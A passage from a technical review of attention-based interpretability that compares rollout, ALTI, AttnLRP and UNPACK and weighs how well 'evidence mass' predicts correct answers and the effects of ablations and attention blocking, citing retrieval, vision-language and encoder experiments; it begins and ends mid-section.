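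Attention sinks make the bias much worse. If every later position in every layer gives 0.60 of its attention to the first token, rollout moves 30% of the other tokens' remaining share to the first token at each layer. After 32 layers, all the other tokens together hold $0.7^{32}$, or about 0.00001. Rollout would credit almost the whole prediction to a token that passes on very little information.

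### Adding values and the MLP

Rollout fails on the sink example because it ignores value vectors. It also leaves out the MLPs, and because it has no negative shares, it can't distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the model's internal vectors change.

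Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà keep the multiplication but replace the attention weights. Their method, ALTI, writes the output $y_i$ of a whole attention block as a sum of vectors $T_{ij}$, one for each position $j$, plus a constant. Each $T_{ij}$ combines the attention weights, values and output matrices of all heads, and $T_{ii}$ also includes the residual path. Layer normalisation becomes a linear step once its scaling factor is held at the value from the actual run. The contribution of $j$ then depends on how close its vector is to the output:

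$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ij}\rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ik}\rVert_1\big)}.$$

This is the distance measure from the previous section, except that each token's vector already includes its attention weight. Multiplying the matrices of $c_{ij}$ across the layers gives each input token's share. The residual path's weight depends on its vector in each layer and is not fixed at one half.

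Ferrando and colleagues compared methods by removing the 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens that each method ranked highest. They then averaged the drop in the probability of the model's original answer, where a larger drop means a better ranking.

| Method, on BERT | Short film reviews (SST-2) | Long film reviews (IMDB) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| attention rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 |
| integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 |
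| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 |

Although rollout succeeded on verb number, it did worse than a standard gradient method. Most of ALTI's advantage seems to come from measuring distance. Multiplying matrices based on vector lengths instead gave 0.134 on short reviews, compared with 0.300 for a version of ALTI that measured distance with the same norm.

ALTI still leaves out the MLP, and its scores can't be negative. If two one-component vectors of 1.5 and −0.5 sum to an output of 1, ALTI gives the first a share of 1 and the second a share of 0, although the second lowered the output by a third. ALTI also explains the final vector rather than a particular prediction made from it, so its scores are the same whichever answer is being examined. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) includes the MLP by setting one token's value vector to zero and measuring how the output of the whole block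 changes at the other positions.

### Tracing signed credit back from the answer

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the answer's logit and works backwards, dividing it among the components of each earlier layer in turn. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that the contributions in every layer add up to that same logit. Early versions for transformers applied the propagation rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the MLPs.

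AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds rules for the softmax and for the products inside attention. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient form that needs one backward pass:

$$r = x \odot \tilde\nabla_x z,$$

where $z$ is the output to explain, $x$ the input vectors and $\tilde\nabla_x$ a gradient with modified rules for attention, normalisation and activation functions. Summing $r$ over a token's components gives a score that can be negative. Suzuki and colleagues object that each new kind of operation in a model needs a rule of its own.

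In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen and colleagues try to derive the division of credit from the structure of the model. An attention head uses weights to select among value vectors, and an MLP uses its neurons' activations to select among learned output vectors, so they treat both in the same way. Their algorithm, UNPACK, works as follows:

1. Each head and MLP starts with its direct contribution to the answer's logit, measured relative to the average over the vocabulary.
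2. A head divides its credit among the positions it read, in proportion to how far each one's weighted value pushed in the credited direction. An MLP does the same with its neurons.
3. The credit of each position or neuron passes to the earlier components that produced it. For a head, a third goes to those that formed the value, a third to those that formed the key and a third to those that formed the query.
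4. The last two steps repeat until all the credit has reached the input tokens.

Evidence mass, rollout and ALTI follow only what a head carries from one position to another. UNPACK's key and query thirds also credit tokens that determined where the head attended. For example, a question can steer a head to the right clause without supplying any of the clause's content.

Dividing signed credit becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 5 and −4 add up to 1, so dividing by their sum would turn one unit of credit into 5 and −4 units, and repeating this over many layers would inflate the numbers further. UNPACK limits this by requiring the size of the divisor to be at least 0.8 times the sum of the absolute contributions, which is 7.2 here. The shares become 0.69 and −0.56, but most of the original unit is lost.

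On the sentences about Alice and Bob, UNPACK's results largely matched the connections that Wang and colleagues had established by intervention. For each of three known connections, it found the expected type of head in at least 95% of attempts. The first "Bob" received 22.2% of the positive credit for the answer "Bob" rather than "Alice", while the second received 7.3%. In control sentences without a repeated name, a name in the second position received 23.9% for predicting itself. The lower credit in the original sentences would be expected if the repetition signal stored at the second "Bob" counts against the name.

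Chen and colleagues then compared methods of scoring tokens on 300 ordinary sentences in GPT-2 small. They set input vectors to zero one at a time, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, and measured the area between the two resulting curves of the predicted word's probability. The area was 0.085 for UNPACK, 0.066 for AttnLRP and about zero for a random order. But it was 0.084 for Information Flow Routes, whose scores are never negative and don't depend on the predicted word. The test therefore gives little reason to prefer signed scores for ranking tokens, although only a signed score can show that a passage counted against the answer.

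A large credit doesn't establish causal use either. First-layer components received high credit whether or not a sentence contained a repeated name, while the heads that mattered for the task lost much of their credit without the repetition. Chen and colleagues could distinguish the two groups only by comparing matched sentences. UNPACK also holds attention weights and activations at their values from the actual run, so a head's credit doesn't reflect how its attention would change if a passage were removed.

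### A lookup that the attention map doesn't show

Two posts on a personal website describe a toy model that shows how attention can differ from use. In the earlier one, *attention is a learned pointer dereference* (June 2026), a small transformer reads a string of bits followed by an address and has to output the bit at that address. When the string is short, a head at the output position puts almost all its weight on the right bit, so the attention map shows the lookup directly.

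The sequel, *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, uses a deeper model and a longer string. Flipping the bit at the address changed the output about 99.5% of the time, and flipping any other bit changed it about 0.5% of the time, so the model clearly depended on the addressed bit. But for most addresses, attention from the final position was hardly concentrated on that bit, so measuring evidence mass at the final position would not have revealed the dependence.

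The author then used activation patching. They ran the model with the addressed bit flipped, restored the original residual stream at one layer and position at a time, and recorded where this brought back the original answer. Over successive layers, the positions where it did so moved from the addressed bit towards the output position. This is the kind of movement described in the example of E, B and F, and it explains how the final position could depend on a bit to which it gave little attention weight.

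The post also suggests that value vectors make up for small attention weights and that the work is spread over many heads, but it doesn't separate these effects from the movement of evidence between positions. The author tested two simpler explanations, that one layer refines a lookup begun by earlier layers and that the addresses are divided among the heads, and both failed.

This is informal evidence from a toy model, and the post doesn't give the string's length or the number of trials. The flip test is still convincing for this model because the task fixes in advance which bit the answer should depend on. Rollout might have recovered some of the path, but the author didn't try it.

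## Whether evidence mass predicts correct answers

Evidence mass at the final position doesn't include information that reaches that position by another route, or reflect what the attended vectors contain. It could still be useful if models mostly answered correctly when it was high and wrongly when it was low. Liu's retrieval experiments give the strongest reason to think they do.

### Liu's retrieval experiments

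Each text contains one evidence statement, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and ends by asking for the river's code. Liu compared texts that differed only in what surrounded the evidence. A short text contains only the evidence and the question. A neutral text adds random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. A competing text fills the same positions with statements in the same form as the evidence, each giving a code for one of 51 nouns drawn at random.

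The loss on a trial is the fall in the probability $p$ of the right code, compared with the short text:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_{\text{short}}}{p}.$$

A loss of 0.69 means that the probability halved, and a loss of 2.3 means that it fell to a tenth.

Neutral text did almost no harm to Qwen2.5-1.5B. The median loss was 0.004 for 32,768 tokens of random numbers, compared with 4.76 for competing text of the same length. Accuracy was between 0.11 and 0.21 with about 8,000 or more tokens of competing text. Neutral text also did little harm to three of the other four models, at least up to about 4,000 tokens. OLMo-2-1B was the exception, with a loss of 0.57 at 2,048 tokens.

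Nearly all the harm came from competing statements that also give a code for the river, which Liu calls conflicts. These occur because the nouns are random. When Liu inserted up to five statements about other nouns, the number inserted explained at most 0.3% of the variance in loss.

Liu then tested whether evidence mass $m$, averaged over the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in the short text, predicts the loss from trial to trial. The table covers texts of up to 2,048 tokens.

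| Model | Trials | Variance in loss explained by $\log(1/m)$ | Explained by log length | Slope on $\log(1/m)$ | Mean loss without a conflict | Mean loss with a conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32,318 | 35% | 3% | 1.40 | 0.18 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40,632 | 58% | 5% | 2.22 | 0.02 | 2.24 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 9,325 | 41% | 7% | 1.68 | 0.02 | 1.38 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 42,005 | 35% | 2% | 3.97 | 0.06 | 2.80 |
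| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,193 | 45% | 8% | 2.75 | 0.34 | 3.24 |

Over 126,473 trials, the logarithm of evidence mass $m$ explained 35–58% of the variance in loss, compared with 23–43% for $m$ itself and only 2–8% for length.

If the probability of the right code fell in proportion to evidence mass, the slope would be 1, but it was higher on every model. Halving the mass is associated with the probability falling to about a fifth of its previous value on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and to about a sixteenth on OLMo-2-1B. These figures are averages from a straight-line fit, and the actual relation is curved. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the mass had dropped to about 0.35, roughly half its level in the short text, and then rose steeply. Liu takes this to mean that a model can lose a fair amount of attention to the evidence without harm and then fails abruptly. The slopes and thresholds differ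 between models, so Liu doesn't propose a general law.

### Rivals take attention and supply a wrong answer

Conflicts raise the problem mentioned at the start. A rival statement draws attention away from the evidence, but it can also make the answer worse in another way, here by offering a different code.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that the eight heads pass on each code in proportion to the attention its statement gets, and that with one rival the right code's logit exceeds the wrong one's by $20(m - r)$, where $r$ is the attention on the rival. The loss is then

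$$\Delta = \log\left(1 + e^{-20(m-r)}\right).$$

Suppose the two statements share 0.70 of the weight. The loss is 0.02 with 0.45 on the evidence and 0.25 on the rival, 0.69 with 0.35 on each, and 4.02 with 0.25 on the evidence and 0.45 on the rival. The curve has a threshold near 0.35, like Liu's. But if the evidence gets 0.25 and the rest goes to an attention sink, the loss is only 0.007. In this example, a low loss requires more attention on the evidence than on the rival, not a particular amount on the evidence. Liu's threshold could be the point where rivals get more attention than the evidence, and measuring the attention on rivals would help test this.

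Conflicts also make the question ambiguous. If a text gives two codes for the river, nothing in the prompt as Liu describes it marks either as right, but Liu counts only the original evidence as correct. On Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, the mean loss was 0.03 with no conflict, 1.37 with one, 2.24 with two and 3.45 with six or more. A model that picked one of two codes by chance and gave it 93% probability and the other 7% would also have a mean loss of 1.37, so the loss with one conflict needn't reflect any failure to find the evidence. In those trials, evidence mass predicts which of two equally good statements the model follows. This is some support for attention as a sign of use, but much weaker support for evidence mass as a predictor of correct answers.

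Among texts without a conflict, $\log(1/m)$ explained only 2–10% of the variance in loss. The losses there are small, which leaves little variance to explain, so the percentage could be low even if attention mattered. But it raises the possibility that the main result comes mostly from the contrast between texts with and without conflicts. For example, if the presence of a conflict accounted for 70% of the variance in $\log(1/m)$ and 70% of the variance in loss, and the two were unrelated among texts of the same kind, evidence mass would still explain 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the variance in loss over all trials.

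Liu's longer texts count against that explanation. Every competing text of 4,096 tokens or more contains at least one conflict, so these texts don't differ in whether a conflict is present. Between about 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, evidence mass still explained 32% of the variance on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 33% on Llama-3.2-3B, while length explained 2% and 3%.

Liu also reports that adding the number of conflicts to evidence mass raises the explained variance by at most four percentage points, and concludes that the mass summarises the effect of the conflicts. This result is harder to interpret because the count gives a rival that has no influence on the model's answer the same weight as one that determines it, whereas attention differs between the two. Evidence mass would therefore predict the loss better than the count even if it were only a sensitive measure of how strong the rivals are. Ruling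 out that explanation would take an experiment that changes the evidence mass without changing the rivals, because a regression can't do so.

Liu chose the heads by their attention in the short text, without looking at the losses in longer texts, so the choice doesn't by itself produce the correlation. However, mass fell from between 0.51 and 0.77 in the short text to between 0.17 and 0.31 in competing text, and part of that fall may come from picking heads with unusually high starting values.

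Liu lists several limits besides the lack of any intervention. The study covers one artificial task and models of at most three billion parameters, far smaller than the models people use for long documents. Liu didn't preregister the analysis of conflicts. And because conflicts accumulate as texts get longer, Liu can't determine what effect statements about other nouns have beyond 2,048 tokens.

### Hiding the filler from attention

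Liu also tested an earlier argument that length lowers performance even when no filler competes for attention. Du and colleagues had hidden filler from a model's attention while keeping every other token at its original position, and performance still fell by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens. They reasoned that length alone must have caused the drop, because the model could not attend to any of the filler.

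Liu repeated the procedure on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and found the same kind of drop. With 30,000 hidden tokens, accuracy fell by between 11 and 18 percentage points in two models. On the retrieval task, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy at 32,768 tokens was between 0.96 and 0.99 when neutral filler was visible to the model and between 0.48 and 0.54 when the same filler was hidden.

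So the drop came from hiding the filler. Liu thinks this is because hiding it leaves a long gap in positions between the visible tokens, which doesn't occur in training. The effect was much smaller on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where hiding filler lowered the score by 0.1 to 0.4. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of visible neutral text and 53.9% with that text hidden. But visible blank space of the same length cut its score to 36.0%, so some kinds of visible padding also lower accuracy. Liu didn't test visible filler on MMLU at greater lengths, so the cause of the larger drops at those lengths is still unclear.

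Blocking attention to filler tokens, which hold nothing relevant, cut the model's retrieval accuracy by almost half. A drop in accuracy after blocking therefore doesn't by itself prove that the model was using the blocked tokens.

These trials could also test evidence mass without involving rivals. In the first layer, hiding filler can only raise the mass, because it removes terms from the softmax denominator without changing the evidence's scores. In later layers, those scores can change too. If Liu's eight heads gave the evidence as much weight as before while accuracy halved, evidence mass would have failed to predict a large effect. If their weight on the evidence fell, evidence mass would have a better record than it does now. Liu measured evidence mass in every condition and released the trial data, so others could check which happened.

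### Attended evidence and wrong answers

If evidence mass measures successful use, answers should be correct more often when it is high. Several studies describe models that attend to the right place and still answer incorrectly, though some show this more clearly than others.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, studied models that answer questions about images, using a dataset in which people had marked the region that holds the answer. They compared the attention per token on that region with that on the rest of the image. In the deeper layers of several model families, the marked region got much more attention, whether or not the model answered correctly. In one example, the model attended to the right part of the picture but wrote "nano receiver" after "Logitech". They suggest that these words often occur together in training text and that this association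 overrode the image.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models see the evidence and fail to use it. But their measure compares image tokens only with each other, so it shows only that how attention is distributed within an image doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The total attention on the evidence might still separate them. That total can be small even when the evidence gets a large share of the image's attention, because the study also found that text tokens get more attention than image tokens in every layer. For example, suppose the whole image gets 5% of the attention, and the marked region covers a tenth of the image but gets three times as much attention per token as the rest. The region then holds a quarter of the image's attention, but its evidence mass is only 0.0125.

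Attention to a region also doesn't prove that the model has extracted the answer from it. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) tests for that extraction directly, with questions about an object's colour, material or shape. Its probe takes the vector at each image token in each layer, applies the matrix the model uses to score its next word, and checks whether the correct word, say "red", ranks above the alternatives. A small classifier combines the results from all layers.

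The probe found the needed information in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. The probe could be wrong, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. They made the object harder to see, for instance by blurring it, and recorded how often the probe then found nothing. They assume that the probe would find nothing at least that often when the information is truly missing, which limits how many of the original errors can be cases where it was missing.

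An alternative probe that relied on attention to the object's region was less accurate, so attention was a poorer guide to whether the information was present. In these errors, the information was present at the image tokens, but the model may have failed because later positions attended to them too little. The errors therefore aren't clear cases of high evidence mass with a wrong answer. Consistent with this explanation, increasing attention to the object corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found the information as when it hadn't.

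Karim and colleagues looked for the information at the position where the model produces its answer. In trials where Qwen2.5-3B had named a wrong candidate, the probe's accuracy was 2% at the input, 8% halfway up the network, and 74%, the figure reported earlier, at the last layer. Only attention moves information between positions, so in most of these failures attention in the upper half of the network must have brought something about the right word to the final position, and the model still chose another word.

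This result comes close to showing that attention can retrieve the evidence and the model can still answer wrongly. However, Karim and colleagues did not measure attention weights, and the information could have travelled through positions outside the evidence. The last layer's vector also directly determines the next-word probabilities, so the probe may have succeeded partly because the right word was a close runner-up.

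The 74% also comes from the easiest of four settings. With 512 tokens of filler instead of 256, the probe's accuracy was 39%. In a second task, the prompt gave one key three values in turn and asked for the first, and the probe recovered it in 35% of failures with the shorter filler and 12% with the longer. Chance was about 2% throughout. In the harder settings, the probe could not recover the right word from most failures, so weak attention to the evidence remains a possible cause.

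### More attention on wrong answers

In some tasks, higher evidence mass predicts wrong answers. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, gave ten open models prompts such as "I suppose that X. Do I suppose that X?", where X was sometimes false. The correct answer is always yes, because the question is about the speaker's belief, but models often answered no when X was false.

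For the prompts with a false claim, Nguyen and Salim measured the share of attention that went from the last prompt token to the claim, averaged over all heads and layers. This is an evidence mass, since the model has to read the claim to see that the question repeats it. This share was higher in all ten models when the answer was wrong. The difference was statistically significant in nine and remained so after a correction for the length of the claim.

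The likely reason is that the models were using the claim for a different task. In a sample of written-out reasoning, 43% of the responses mainly checked whether the claim was true. On false claims, these responses were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. Telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy from 48% to 81% on false claims with verbs such as "believe" and "think". Evidence mass can therefore be high because a model is relying heavily on a passage to answer a different question from the one it was asked.

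Nguyen and Salim then lowered the attention scores on the claim while the models were answering. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 73.9% to 82.4%, and its ability to judge whether the same claims were true hardly changed. None of the other nine models improved significantly, so although the correlation held in nearly every model, it was shown to be causal in only one. Nguyen and Salim tried only this kind of suppression, at four strengths, and a different intervention might have found a causal effect in more models.

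Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, found a relation that changed direction between layers. They wrote 300 false statements and gave each to eight models, once by itself and once inside a routine request that specified a task and an output format and discouraged extra comments. Models that corrected a statement in isolation often let it pass in the request, at rates from 19% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 90% for GPT-5.1.

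Chen and colleagues compared the attention on 134 statements that Qwen3.5-9B corrected when they appeared alone but not when they appeared in a request. In layers 3 to 11, a statement got about 0.6 times as much attention in the request as it did alone. In layers 19 to 27, it got 2 to 2.3 times as much. An average over all layers can hide both changes or show only the larger one. For example, if a statement's attention when alone were 0.10 in both groups of layers, the request would change it to 0.06 in the first group and about 0.21 in the second, and the average across the two groups would rise from 0.10 to 0.135. A researcher who saw only that average would conclude that the statement got more attention when the model failed to correct it.

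Chen and colleagues argue that the model's decision forms in the middle layers, so the early drop in attention matters and the late rise comes too late to affect it. This fits the finding that the internal vectors for correcting and complying separate most clearly in those layers. But the request also contains more text than the other prompt, which alone could lower the statement's share of attention in the early layers. The model corrected about half of the statements inside requests, and comparing those with the ones it let pass would hold the type of prompt fixed and show whether attention differs with the outcome.

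Evidence mass does carry information about the answer in these two studies. But the pattern in Liu's experiments, that low mass predicts wrong answers, would have led to the wrong conclusion for Nguyen and Salim's prompts and for the late layers in Chen and colleagues' comparison.

### Evidence mass as a research result

Other papers use evidence mass, or a ratio based on it, as an outcome measure. They report that a new method raises attention to the evidence, or that reasoning lowers it, and treat the change as a sign that the model is using the evidence better or worse.

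Yuan and colleagues trained models on synthetic questions about long documents and compared them with models trained on four other datasets. They placed the document with the answer at one of five positions among 20. Models trained on their data found it almost every time, while accuracy for some of the others fell to about 71% or 40% at the worst position. Their models also had the highest evidence mass at every position. They take this as further support for their view that the training helps models locate and attend to what matters.

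The evidence mass may have a simpler explanation, though this would not affect the accuracy results. The training responses quote the evidence word for word at each step, and a model usually attends to a sentence while copying it. Yuan and colleagues average the mass over all generated tokens, including quotations. Suppose two models both have an evidence mass of 0.05 when they state the answer, but one spends 40% of its response on quotations, during which its mass is 0.30. Its average is 0.15, and the other's is 0.05.

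To show better use, they would need to measure the mass at the answer tokens alone, or feed both models the same response and compare their attention on it. They would also need to change the fact in the evidence and see whether their models' answers follow it more often. They already have a useful comparison in a version trained without the citations, which scored 5.3 points lower on average with Qwen2.5-7B and 4.1 points lower with Llama-3.1-8B. If its evidence mass fell much more than its accuracy, quotation would explain most of the difference in attention.

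Tao and colleagues propose a replacement for normalised queries and keys that keeps information about the length of the incoming vector. They inserted evidence into irrelevant text and measured the ratio of attention on the evidence to attention on the irrelevant text, from the last token of the question and averaged over layers. In seven-billion-parameter models with one piece of evidence, the ratio was 0.338 for their method, 0.272 for standard attention and 0.238 for normalisation. The method's advantage over normalisation grew from 25% with 32 tokens to 85% with 600.

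They carefully describe the result as stronger contrast in attention. It would also show that the model with the higher ratio uses the evidence more if that model answered those prompts correctly more often and if removing the evidence changed its answers more. A fair comparison would have to include the lengths of value vectors, which can differ between separately trained models. The models of each size also share the same random seed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the ratio varies between training runs. They report accuracy on eight tasks, such as common-sense and science questions, but none of these tests retrieval from long texts.

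*Don't Blink* makes the opposite kind of claim, that falling evidence mass shows a model relying less on the evidence. It tested three models that reason at length about images, on 300 questions from each of three benchmarks. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, attention on the marked regions fell by 53% to 91% between the first token of reasoning and the last token of the answer. The paper calls this drop "evidence collapse".

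Dilution alone could cause such a fall, because the reasoning adds tokens to the softmax denominator. If the added tokens double the denominator, the evidence mass halves even though the evidence tokens' scores haven't changed. The paper argues that harmless redistribution can't explain the drop because absolute attention on the marked regions also falls, but dilution would lower absolute attention too. The model may also have written the evidence into its reasoning and then attended to that text, as the letter-counting models did.

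The paper's own comparison of right and wrong answers gives mixed support for using attention to the image to predict correctness. On HallusionBench, which uses altered images to provoke errors, wrong answers went with less attention to the image throughout the reasoning. On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about diagrams and figures, wrong answers began with more attention to the image than right ones and ended with less, so an average over the whole reasoning could show no difference. On the expert-level questions of MMMU_Pro, attention to the image overlapped heavily between right and wrong answers for the two Qwen models.

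Adding attention as an input to a general error predictor often made its predictions worse on a new benchmark. A narrower rule helped on tasks where the model has to keep referring to the image. It treated confident answers with little attention to the image as unreliable. When the model answered 90% of the questions, the rule lowered the error rate among those answers by up to 1.9 percentage points. On tasks with symbolic reasoning, low attention to the image was harmless.

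To establish that a model has stopped using an image, the researchers would need to alter the marked region after the model has written its reasoning and before it answers. If the answer changes, the model was still using the image, however small the evidence mass had become. If the answer doesn't change, they would also need to alter the region before the reasoning starts, to find out whether the model had used it earlier and recorded the result in its reasoning.

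## Whether evidence mass predicts the effect of interventions

If evidence mass measures use, intervening on passages, layers and heads with more of it should have a larger effect. The result depends on the type of intervention, because deleting a sentence, blocking attention to it and ablating a head that attends to it remove different things from the computation.

### What each intervention tests

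| Intervention | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| deleting the evidence | does the output depend on the evidence by any route? | a second source of the same information hides the dependence |
| changing its content | does the answer follow what the evidence states? | the new content may contradict the rest of the prompt |
| blocking attention to it | does the output need this particular route? | softmax strengthens everything else, and other routes stay open |
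| ablating a head | does the output need anything this head does? | other heads compensate, or the code removes the wrong thing |
| raising or lowering attention | does the amount of attention matter in itself? | the actual shift may be smaller than the researcher intended |

Removing information from a model's input and changing it can give opposite impressions of what the model uses. Khan and colleagues tested their fine-tuned Laya encoder on 951 multiple-choice questions, where its normal accuracy was 86.4%. Deleting every option's description lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, and replacing every option's name with a letter lowered it by 1.2. These small drops suggested that the model hardly depended on either. But when the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, accuracy fell to 33.1%. The model could rely on names or descriptions when the other was missing,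 so its dependence on them appeared only when they disagreed. A drawback of the swap is that it shows how the model handles contradictory options, which few real users would write.

As mentioned earlier, blocking attention to some tokens increases a head's weight on the others. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, write out the effect. Let $a$ be the head's total weight on the blocked tokens, $P$ the part of its output that comes from them, and $U$ the rest. If the head's inputs stay the same, blocking changes its output by

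$$-P + \frac{a}{1-a}\,U.$$

One head in Laya gives 75% of its attention to the option's name. Blocking the name multiplies the head's attention to every other token by about four, so its output would change even if the name's value vectors were all zero. The multiplier grows with $a$, the attention mass on the blocked tokens. Attention mass can therefore correlate with the effect of blocking partly because of this rescaling, whatever the blocked tokens contain. Blocking can also put a model in a state that never occurred in training, which is probably why hiding irrelevant filler halved retrieval accuracy in Liu's experiments.

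Ablating a head removes its entire output, including the part that comes from tokens other than the evidence. The result also depends on what replaces that output and on whether the code actually removes that head.

### An audit of head ablation

In October 2026, Huang audited existing code for ablating attention heads and found that it didn't ablate single heads (*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, 2026). Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, and each head has its own 64 components in the input to the output matrix $W_O$. In the output of $W_O$, each of the 768 components is a sum over all 12 heads. The code zeroed 64 of these output components, so it removed part of every head's contribution and left most of the chosen head's contribution in place. It should have zeroed the chosen head's 64 components in the input to $W_O$.

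Huang ran both versions on a copying task to see how much this matters. The model reads four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and has to produce the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects from the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and no head was among the five most important in both. Even if attention had been exactly proportional to the heads' true effects, its correlation with the faulty measurements would have been only 0.057. The faulty hook would have led a researcher to conclude wrongly that attention doesn't predict a head's effect.

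Measuring accuracy can also hide an intervention's effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the arithmetic questions that Huang used for comparison. Removing a head can't lower accuracy that is already zero, and when accuracy is near 100%, removing a head can make the model much less confident without changing its answer. The log-probability of the right answer shows the effect in both cases.

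Huang then picked the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. The effect was real but not clearly specific to copying. It was 0.139 larger for copying than for arithmetic, but random sets of heads showed at least as large a difference about 8% of the time. In a larger repeat, the difference shrank to 0.056, and random sets matched or exceeded it 27% of the time. Four of the five heads were in the first two layers, where removing a head can disturb everything that follows.

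These results come from two small models of one family and don't include attention weights, and Huang replaced head outputs only with zeros. But they show that any comparison between attention and head effects needs a correctly placed hook, an outcome measure that can still change, and a larger effect from the most important heads than from a control on new data.

### Layers and heads in the Laya encoder

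Khan and colleagues compared attention with two kinds of intervention in the same model. Attention on the option names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking across layers, but only 0.01 with the effect of ablation across heads.

For each window of four consecutive layers, the comparison across layers averaged the attention from each option's marker token to that option's name. It then blocked those connections in the window and measured how much less often the model followed a misplaced name. The comparison across heads measured one head's attention to the name, then replaced that head's whole output with its average over other inputs and measured the change in the score gap between the option with the right name and the option with the right description. Across heads, the 95% interval for the correlation between attention and this change ran from −0.08 to 0.11.

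Blocking removes only what the markers read from the names, which is all the attention mass describes, while ablation removes everything a head does. Heads in layers 0, 11 and 12 were among those whose removal weakened name-following most, although blocking the markers' attention to the names before layer 12 had little effect. Those heads may have helped to build the vectors that later heads read. A head that does this can strongly affect name-following even if it has no attention from the marker to the name.

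Ablating other heads made the model follow the name more. The largest increases came from heads in layers 16 and 17, in the middle of the window where blocking worked best. Attention mass is never negative, so it can't distinguish heads that suppressed the name from heads that promoted it.

Redundancy adds to the mismatch between evidence mass and the effect of interventions, because when several heads read the same name, removing one leaves the others in place. Blocking the names in layer 16 alone cut name-following by 41 percentage points, although no single head accounted for more than 9.

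The heads did differ in their effects, even though attention failed to predict the differences. Khan and colleagues ranked the heads by effect on two types of question and tested the ranking on two others. Ablating the top 40 cut name-following from 75% to 41%, compared with 70% for random sets of 40, though it also lowered accuracy on unaltered questions from 90% to 75%. However, a rank correlation over 448 heads is a harsh test when only 21 of them changed the score gap by more than one unit. A measure that put the 21 most influential heads at the top and ordered the other 427 at random would have a correlation of only 0.13.

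The result for layers is weaker than it looks. Neighbouring four-layer windows share two layers, so the 13 windows are not independent. If they were, a correlation of 0.73 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.9. Only seven such windows fit into 28 layers without overlapping, and with seven independent points the interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.96. Most of the ranked windows are also ones where blocking had almost no effect. Khan and colleagues call the correlation suggestive.

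Attention was clearly misleading in some early layers. Layers 5 and 6 were among the six layers that gave the names the most attention, yet blocking the names in windows within layers 0 to 7 changed the rate of name-following by at most 0.6 points. Activation patching suggests that the information the markers took from the names in layers 5 and 6 made no difference to the outcome because the markers attended to the names again in later layers. Copying the markers' vectors from a run with the original names into a run with swapped names had almost no effect before layer 13.

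The attention on the text itself is a better example, because the text is the evidence for the answer. The markers put 24% of their attention on it in layer 12 and 33% in the last layer. Blocking that attention in all 28 layers did not change accuracy, which stayed at 90.3%. Choosing the option that fits a text requires information from the text, so that information must have reached the decision by another route. It could have travelled through the words of the options, which can attend to the text, or through two further layers that mix all tokens after the encoder. Inferring from the markers' high evidence mass that the model uses the text would have been correct, even though the model didn't need those connections to maintain its accuracy.

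Models with similar attention can also respond very differently to the same intervention. Khan and colleagues trained a second version of the model partly on shuffled names. It distributed its attention to names across layers in nearly the same way as the first version (rank correlation 0.96), but blocking the names in layers 14 to 17 lowered its name-following only from 11% to 5%, compared with 67% to 16% in the first version. The second version still read the names, since it followed the name 56% of the time when the researchers instead blocked the markers' attention to the descriptions. The effect of reading a name therefore depended on how strongly the description counteracted it.

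### Weights that run over depth

Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, asks whether a different set of softmax weights predicts the effect of interventions. The weights come from block attention residuals, which replace the residual stream's plain sum of layer outputs with a learned weighted average of the outputs of earlier blocks of layers. They apply to blocks of layers rather than tokens, so they don't measure attention to evidence. They are useful here because the model's computation depends on them directly, and a researcher can remove one source and rescale the weights on the others.

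Javadov did this in a 28-layer model with 0.6 billion parameters, using 200 questions that asked for the value belonging to a key. The loss below is how much the log-probability of the right answer falls when a source is unavailable.

| Source | Part of the layer that receives it | Average weight | Loss when removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| current block | MLP | 0.603 | 1.25 |
| older blocks | attention | 0.368 | 1.89 |
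| current block | attention | 0.338 | 2.44 |
| token embeddings | MLP | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| token embeddings | attention | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| last completed block | attention | 0.099 | 0.02 |
| last completed block | MLP | 0.085 | 0.06 |
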